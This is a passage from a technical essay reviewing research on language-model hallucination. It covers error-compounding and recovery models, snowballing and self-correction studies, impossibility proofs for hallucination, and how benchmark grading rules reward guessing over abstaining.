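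If $r = 0$, this is LeCun's formula. For any higher $r$, the last term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches $r/(e+r)$. The table uses $e = 0.01$.

| Recovery probability $r$ | On track after 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A model that takes 20 tokens on average to get back on track ($r = 0.05$) would therefore be on track 83% of the time, no matter how long the answer is.

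Ending on track is different from never making a mistake. In a maths problem only the final number may matter, but a false sentence in a biography is still false even if the next one is true. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and adds that such error rates depend on the model, prompts, decoding rule and evaluator, and don't follow from the architecture alone.

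Some errors may also be permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model with a third state, permanent failure, which a run can enter after going off track. It sets the chance of going off track to 3% per step and the chance of an uncorrected error becoming a permanent failure to 5%. With no recovery, half of all runs would fail within about 44 steps. With a 50% chance of recovery at each step, half would fail within about 270 steps. Survival still falls exponentially in the long run, as in LeCun's curve, but with a much smaller $e$.

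His tree makes recovery impossible by definition, because a token leads out of it only if no continuation could produce a correct answer. Very few tokens do that. After "March", a model can still continue with "or rather, I don't have a reliable date for her", which most readers would accept. If $e$ counts every wrong token instead, a rate of 1% is more plausible, but those errors are often recoverable. The argument combines this higher error rate with the permanence that comes from the first definition. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by counting only commitments to a meaning from which the model can no longer reach the right one. It gets exponential decay by assuming that such a commitment has at least some fixed probability at every step, but that assumption is the point in dispute.

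Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes to settle the question by testing whether LeCun's curve or a two-state curve better fits the success rates of real systems. The systems would include a verifier, such as a proof checker, so they could detect a bad step and try again. The post reports no results yet.

A better reason to doubt that models recover from errors is that training on human text seldom shows them how to continue after their own mistakes. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter's example in which a model analysing a chess game writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model has few examples of what should follow it. The commenter thought that a large enough collection of model mistakes with corrections would solve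 the problem but was unlikely ever to exist.

In the discussion below the post, another commenter replied that models can already write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models recover. The missing examples of self-correction are also easier to produce than the first commenter expected, since developers can generate them automatically. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes sampling many solutions from a model, finding the wrong ones, and turning them into self-corrected examples for training.

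### Snowballing

When a model doesn't recover, an early error can lead to more. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, so its figures are dated. The models were asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning, and were usually wrong. They then gave a false justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

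Zhang and colleagues asked each model about each of its false claims in a new session. GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore could reject most of these claims but generated them anyway after a wrong first word. Every claim checked was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise these percentages. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to wrong text in the context, which strengthens the model's association with the false output.

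Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the errors. Both models got every senator question right, and error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim. Raising the temperature made little difference.

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect with a simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier outputs with totals, making a chosen share of them wrong. The more wrong totals there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored only whether a model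 added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an inherited wrong total didn't count against it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but also got worse after a faulty one.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. At eight billion parameters, this ratio was 1.71, but the larger model still made fewer mistakes in both situations. The share of claims that were false after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these shares by the ratios shows that the share that were false after a false one fell from about 80% to about 50%.

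The paper's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable doesn't follow from its results, because on one benchmark the largest model was far more accurate than the smallest throughout its answers. The share of claims that were false rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% in the smallest model, and from 11% to about 28% in the largest. The largest model deteriorated more only in relative terms, with a 153% increase compared with 14%. Some of the deterioration may also be unrelated to earlier errors, because answers often begin with the best-known facts and move on to more obscure ones.

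Chakrabarti's intervention is stronger evidence that something during generation contributes to hallucination. It used a stronger model to find risky positions and adjust a weaker model's probabilities there, which cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Because the method needs the stronger model at every step, the result doesn't show that the weaker model could have avoided the errors alone.

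### Self-correction in newer models

Models that reason at length before answering seem much less affected by their earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier total was wrong, possibly because the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the input also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

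In a related test, the researchers gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning reached no more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of the same model, reached more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors occurred at a constant rate with no recovery, GPT-5 could have made only about one error per 10,000 additions. We can't tell from the result whether it made so few errors or corrected some along the way, but neither possibility fits LeCun's pessimism.

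*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning to test whether they could recover. Models in the R1 family still gave the right final answer to 55% to 78% of school maths problems, although they explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. A wrong statement can therefore remain in the text without making the final answer wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, recovered by explicitly backtracking in 43% of these problems and in 82% of a harder set.

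Other tests are less encouraging. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when a user presents the same errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts the average rate of this "blind spot" at 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made corrections more likely, so the models had some ability to correct themselves that they didn't normally use. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) also found that four small open models failed mainly at noticing errors, though they solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

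The advantage of reasoning models also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer after at least one detected failure. Reasoning models recovered in this way two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. On one set of visual puzzles, they recovered only 23% of the time.

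For agents, which act as well as write, correcting a statement may not be enough. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 55% of 1,202 errors in desktop computer tasks and 33% of 201 errors in web tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which distinguishes correcting an error from fully recovering from it. Its best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a repair plan. In one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors with a plan but never fully recovered. These results suggest that $r$ is well above zero but varies too much across models and tasks for a single long-run figure to describe them all.

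### Deleting and revising tokens

A correction written in ordinary text leaves the mistake in the model's input. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave a model a backspace token that deletes the previous token, so later steps no longer depend on the deleted token. To show the model how to use it, they occasionally inserted a random wrong token into the training text, followed by a backspace. They also extended the loss to text the model had generated, penalising it for drifting into sequences unlike the training data.

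With this method, text generated by Llama-2-7B scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human writing, compared with 0.85 after ordinary training. Adding the backspace token without the new loss gave 0.84, so the ability to delete did not help by itself. The model also did better on arithmetic than one with ordinary training.

Cundy and Ermon inserted wrong digits at the start of an arithmetic answer in four examples, and the model deleted them every time. They report three correct final answers, but two of the four printed answers are wrong, including 4417 where the solution is 4407. Deleting an error lets the model try again, but the new attempt may also be wrong.

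More recent methods work on longer passages. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes checkpoints at which a model can erase an uncertain stretch of reasoning and generate it again. Such methods need some sign that a passage is wrong. A random digit or a failed proof step may be such a sign, but a false birthday looks just like a true one. MAUVE doesn't measure truth either, so the improvement in MAUVE score is little evidence about hallucination.

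### Going wrong without compounding

Compounding can't explain most errors in short answers. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a five-token answer would be correct about 95% of the time, but o4-mini got 75% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrong. If a model has never learned Ada Quill's birthday, "March" is a guess at the first token, so no earlier mistake could have caused it. The model can already be more likely to answer than to abstain before it emits that token, so letting it delete tokens wouldn't help unless it also learned when to delete them.

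Conversely, a model that makes a mistake in a long calculation may have all the knowledge it needs. Abstaining would avoid the wrong answer but leave unsolved a problem that the model could have solved by checking its work.

A model can also abstain partway through an answer. It might correctly describe Ada Quill's research, then reach her date of birth and say that it doesn't know the date. The earlier tokens don't prevent this, even if they include a false start. LeCun's formula treats the length $n$ as given, but a model can stop when it runs out of facts and so avoid the errors it would have made by continuing.

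## Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable, and what they assume

Several papers prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate. The proofs make different assumptions, and some define hallucination so broadly that "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. To apply a proof to a real chatbot, we need to know whether the proof treats abstention as an error and whether it depends on the model generating text one token at a time.

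### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error rate of base models in a 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), in May 2026. They argue that to generate only valid text, a model must in effect be able to tell valid text from errors. If the training data gives it no way to do this for certain statements, it will also make mistakes when it generates statements of that kind.

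They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so bad data can't explain the result. As before, $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a text from $\mathcal{E}$.

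Next they define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. The share of examples that the model then gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

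$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, measures miscalibration, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates those texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

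The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Each error above it has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its classification error rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the classification task. The model must also generate texts from below the threshold about 30% of the time, give or take $\delta$. It gives each valid text there a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid texts can account for only a little of this, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest must be errors.

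The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that give Ada Quill a birthday, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every statement, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 0.99725, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

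### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{A}$ by a number $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one again. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(\mathcal{A})\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) + s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})\bigr)$$

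At $s = 1$, the slope of this function is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ will lower the loss. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, so it should bring $\delta$ close to zero, as long as the network is flexible enough to make roughly that change.

The empirical support is less direct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those graphs compare the model's confidence in an answer with its accuracy, whereas $\delta$ concerns the probabilities of whole texts at a single threshold.

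A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but this makes $\delta$ large. Suppose that when Ada Quill's birthday comes up, the training text gives the correct date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. But it gives that reply a probability of 1, while the reply's share of the training text is 0.2, so $\delta$ is 0.8. The bound then falls below zero, so the theorem doesn't rule this model out.

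Pretraining pushes a model away from this solution. If a model that hasn't learned the date gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the 365 dates, its average loss on this question is 8.4. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest the same way, its average loss is 5.2. The second model fits the training text better, even though about 80% of its replies are false birthdays.

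This is why adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version. How often people write "I don't know" after a certain kind of question may have little to do with whether the model has learned the answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how often a base model will face questions it can't answer. This rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data, excluding examples that say "I don't know". It is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability that the next observation will be something new.

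Imagine removing one training example at random and checking whether its fact appears anywhere in the rest. It will be missing exactly when the example was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of training examples that would have been new to a model trained on all the others, and it should be close to the share of new examples that will be unfamiliar. If fact $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of being the subject of any one example, the two expected values after $N$ examples are

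$$\text{singleton rate} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \text{unseen share} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}$$

These differ by at most $1/N$.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's, the rate is 0.20. Kalai and colleagues sometimes describe it loosely as the fraction of birthday facts that appear once, which here would be 20/21, or about 0.95.

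The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others, so no pattern in the data helps to predict it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the bound by treating the correct answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen after training has finished. This is valid because training can't depend on an answer that isn't in the data.

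Suppose the trained model, used as a classifier, accepts 30% of the possible dates for a person it has never seen. It then has a 30% chance of accepting the correct date and also accepts about 30% of the wrong ones. It is wrong on 70% of the valid examples and 30% of the errors, and the average is one half. Any other percentage gives the same average. Unseen facts therefore add half their share to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, and the factor of 2 in the first inequality turns this back into the full share. With corrections for chance, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

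$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, $K$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, the bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{10^4} \approx 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$$

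At least 18% of the base model's replies would be false birthdays. The correction for chance matters a lot with less data. The bound drops to about 8% with a million examples and below zero with 100,000.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm that almost reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. For a question it hasn't seen answered, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the birthday example its error rate is at most about 0.20.

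If we change one rule, so that the algorithm always abstains on questions it hasn't seen answered, it makes no errors. Its $\delta$ rises from zero to about 0.20, which cancels the bound. So the theorem shows that a learner can't abstain on all those questions and also match the training text. It doesn't show that a learner lacks the information it needs to abstain, since this algorithm can check which answers it has stored. A neural network has no list of stored answers to check, and its internal signals of what it has learned are much less reliable.

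The theorem therefore gives limited information about a deployed chatbot. It allows the model to abstain, but the high error rate follows only if the model stays calibrated to its training text, and post-training can change this calibration. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate could be higher.

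### Tests and exceptions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. "Monofact" is their word for a fact that appears once. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of monofacts increased. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases and helped most when there were many monofacts.

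Both results fit the theory, but a training set of about 5,000 examples is tiny compared with the text used to train a commercial model. The intervention supports the narrower claim that a model can hallucinate less if it matches its training distribution less closely. It isn't a method for teaching a model to abstain.

The singleton rate can't explain every hallucination. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong, which is consistent with the theory. But books and papers tend to appear many times too, on publishers' sites, authors' web pages and reference lists, and language models are well known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

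They also prove a theorem about models badly suited to a task. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. The theorem assumes that each prompt has exactly one valid continuation, so it doesn't allow abstention. The trigram model is also the only one of their examples in which a fault in next-word prediction causes the errors. That fault is the two-word limit, which doesn't apply to a modern language model because it can use the whole sentence.

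### Does the proof depend on next-token prediction?

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming hallucination on token-by-token generation, partly because their bound applies to density estimation in general, which means fitting any probability distribution to a collection of texts. The proof uses only the probability of each complete text, so it would also apply to a model that produced a whole reply at once, provided it was equally well calibrated.

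We can also turn any distribution over complete texts into next-token probabilities. If "March 12" and "March 3" have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, and no other text begins with "March", then "March" has a probability of 0.10 as the first token, and "12" has a probability of 0.6 after "March". Generating text one token at a time from these probabilities gives the same distribution as picking a complete reply. Kalai and colleagues compare this to people, who also produce one word at a time. They accept that a particular architecture can add further errors.

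The second point is a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system could consist of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" to everything else. If its database were correct, it would never hallucinate.

A token-by-token model could produce the same replies as the database, so next-token generation doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. But the database avoids errors partly because it answers so few questions, so the example doesn't show that developers can train a network to be this reliable while still answering a wide range of them.

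The *Nature* version leaves out both passages and gives next-word prediction a more prominent role. In the abstract, Kalai and colleagues blame "next-word prediction" and accuracy-based tests for rewarding guesses. But the theorem still covers any distribution over texts. They use "next-word prediction" to mean writing the probability of a text as a product of word probabilities, which is possible for every such distribution. Their argument depends on training that fits a model to text. They also say that a model given further training should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

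### Validity and breadth

Another group of proofs concerns whether a model can produce only valid text and still cover everything worth producing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe this as a game. An opponent picks a "language", meaning a set of strings, from a list that may be infinitely long, then reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the learner must produce one it hasn't seen. The learner succeeds if, after some finite point, every string it produces belongs to the language.

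They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, which is a list whose entries we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that learners often can't work out which language the opponent picked, and it means that producing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that, at each step, the algorithm keeps a sequence of languages that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before. It then produces a string from the smallest of these languages that it has reached on the list. Eventually the correct language joins the sequence. Any languages after it are subsets of it, so their strings are also valid.

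The method is safe because it favours small languages, but it may leave out many valid strings. Suppose one language on the list contains all even numbers. For each even number $m$, the list also has a language with every even number up to $m$ but only multiples of 4 after that. The opponent has revealed 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the learner produces 12 next, it will be right whether the language contains all even numbers or is the one with $m = 10$. If it produces 14, it will be wrong in the second case.

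Seeing 14 later would rule out $m = 10$ but not $m = 14$, so the learner can never be sure that all even numbers are valid. It can always avoid invalid numbers by producing only multiples of 4 beyond the largest number it has seen, but if the language contains all even numbers, it will leave out half of the remaining valid ones.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between validity and breadth, and notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether it was necessary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas took up that question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or suffer mode collapse, meaning that it fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

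None of this depends on next-token prediction, since the learner can produce its strings by any method. But the learner can't abstain, because the definition in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) requires it to output, at every step, a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. "I don't know" would be a correct output only if it happened to be a string in the language that the opponent hadn't yet revealed.

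A deployed chatbot that avoids false statements by saying only what it has strong evidence for will sometimes withhold true ones. This trade-off may be acceptable, since users rarely need every valid reply to a question, and the loss matters to them only when the chatbot omits facts rather than alternative wordings. The proofs don't establish how large the loss would be, or how long a learner needs before its errors stop. The learner in the game sees only valid strings, whereas developers can also show a chatbot which replies were wrong.

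### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with an output. The proof does not depend on how the model works inside, so it covers every architecture and is not specific to next-token prediction.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, and all possible inputs. They then define the "correct" output for each input so that it differs from what the model with the same number produces. This table shows the start of such a list, with invented outputs.

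| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **March** | June | I don't know |
| Model 1 | May | **I don't know** | June |
| Model 2 | March | May | **June** |
| Correct output | April | April | April |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose the correct output for question $i$ to differ from the outputs of models 0 to $i$. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on every question from number 2 onwards.

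In the table, model 1's output "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because the paper's definitions give each input exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination. Abstaining avoids hallucination only if "I don't know" is that one output. The definitions would also count a correct answer as a hallucination if it were worded differently.

Later in the paper, Xu and colleagues write that a model can refuse any number of questions by saying "I don't know", and that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. This uses "hallucinate" in its ordinary sense, which differs from the definition behind their theorems. In the ordinary sense, their argument supports a weaker conclusion, that whenever a model answers a question outside its training data, we can imagine a world in which the answer is wrong.

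The real world isn't chosen to make models wrong, however. One theorem concerns putting things in order, such as historical events by date. For any model, there is an ordering that it gets wrong even after training on many comparisons. But the order of real events was fixed before anyone asked a model about it, so we can't infer from the theorem how often a model gets that order wrong.

Xu and colleagues have a stronger case with problems that require too much computation, such as listing every string of $n$ characters made from two letters. There are $2^n$ of these strings, or about $10^{15}$ when $n$ is 50, so a model with a realistic time limit can't write them all out. But the model doesn't have to say anything false. It could reply that the list is too long to produce, which is true and useful, although the paper's definition would count that reply as a hallucination.

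Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, study hard problems through questions that ask for the decryption of a coded message, and they count "I don't know" as a valid answer. A model that can't break the code can then avoid an error by abstaining, though a calibrated base model may still guess.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument and adds a proof based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a language model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

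In their theorem, though, the model can output only 0 or 1, so it has no way to abstain. A system that could also answer "I don't know" could run each program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program has stopped by then, and abstain otherwise. It would never be wrong, but it would leave many questions unanswered.

For a deployed system, these results rule out a model that answers every possible question correctly, but not one that answers some questions and abstains on the rest. Xu and colleagues also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside knowledge, such as a search engine or database, and that it doesn't explain mistakes on problems a model is able to solve. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model gives a false birthday or miscounts the letters in a word.

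### Infinitely many errors, but very rare ones

Even if a model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, users may almost never see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this reply to the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in every million questions they ask.

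Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single set of correct answers on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. They also use a more reasonable definition of hallucination, which allows an input to have several acceptable outputs. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and a model may say so when asked whether it is true. But abstention isn't always acceptable, because the result has to hold for every possible choice of acceptable outputs, including ones that never allow "I don't know".

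They then prove that the probability of hallucination can be as small as we like. For any target $\epsilon_H$ and any small allowance $\epsilon_T$ for unlucky training data, there is a number of training examples after which

$$\Pr\bigl(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\bigr) < \epsilon_H$$

with a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon_T$. Here $S$ is a random input, $h(S)$ is the model's output, and $F_0(S)$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The training examples must all be correct and must come from the same distribution as the inputs that users will send.

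The learning algorithm in the proof memorises every training example and returns an empty string for any other input. Given enough examples, the training set will contain nearly every input that is likely to come up.

The proof can require an enormous amount of data, because the amount grows exponentially with the length of the input. Even with an alphabet of only 27 characters, there are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ strings as long as "What is Ada Quill's birthday?" Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and don't recommend the algorithm. They show that no method could do much better without assumptions about the structure of language, and real models exploit that structure.

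Their result answers the diagonal argument well by showing that infinitely many errors needn't matter in practice. If a deployed system hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its training, and developers may be able to improve both. But the proof gives little reason to expect they can make hallucinations negligible with the data they have.

It is also consistent with the singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues. An algorithm that has seen nearly every likely question many times has a singleton rate close to zero, so the bound no longer implies that it must hallucinate. Real training sets are nowhere near that point for obscure facts.

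The memorising algorithm makes errors only because Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination whenever it isn't among the acceptable outputs. If we counted empty replies as abstentions, the algorithm would never hallucinate, however little data it had. It would be much like the question-and-answer database, except that it would give an empty reply instead of "I don't know".

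## How training and grading teach models to guess or to abstain

Pretraining leaves a base model that tends to guess when it lacks a fact. Developers then train the model further and compare versions by their test scores. Both steps need a rule for scoring replies, and that rule determines whether "I don't know" can ever score better than a guess.

### Why guessing beats abstaining on most tests

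The most common grading rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Even with no information about Ada Quill, a model that names a date earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues call this binary grading and prove that abstaining is strictly worse than the best guess. Their proof assumes that every question has an answer that would score 1, so at least one possible answer must have a positive probability of being right. The assumption fails for a string of random characters or a question nobody can answer, unless the test lists abstention as the correct answer. Without an answer that would score 1, every reply scores 0, so binary grading rewards neither guessing nor abstaining.

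A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still scores 0, answering earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, we set $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3. A model with a confidence of 0.6 would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At a confidence of 0.8 it would earn 0.2, so it should answer.

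The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, which contradicts its own formula. With that penalty, answering would score better than abstaining whenever confidence was above 67%, so a model with 70% confidence would gain by ignoring the stated threshold. The *Nature* version has the correct value of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that gives $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error. At 60% confidence, answering then scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0.75, so abstaining is still the better choice.

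### What popular tests reward

For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the science exam GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its scoring instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a hallucination could score higher than an admission of ignorance.

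The survey covers only ten tests, and abstention matters more for some than for others. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, which has little to do with missing knowledge.

Some tests separate abstentions from errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and skips those it isn't confident about. But developers often quote only the share of correct answers, which treats a skipped question like a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score", used in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, so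 answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

No single confidence threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many. They want to add these rules to popular existing tests, because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

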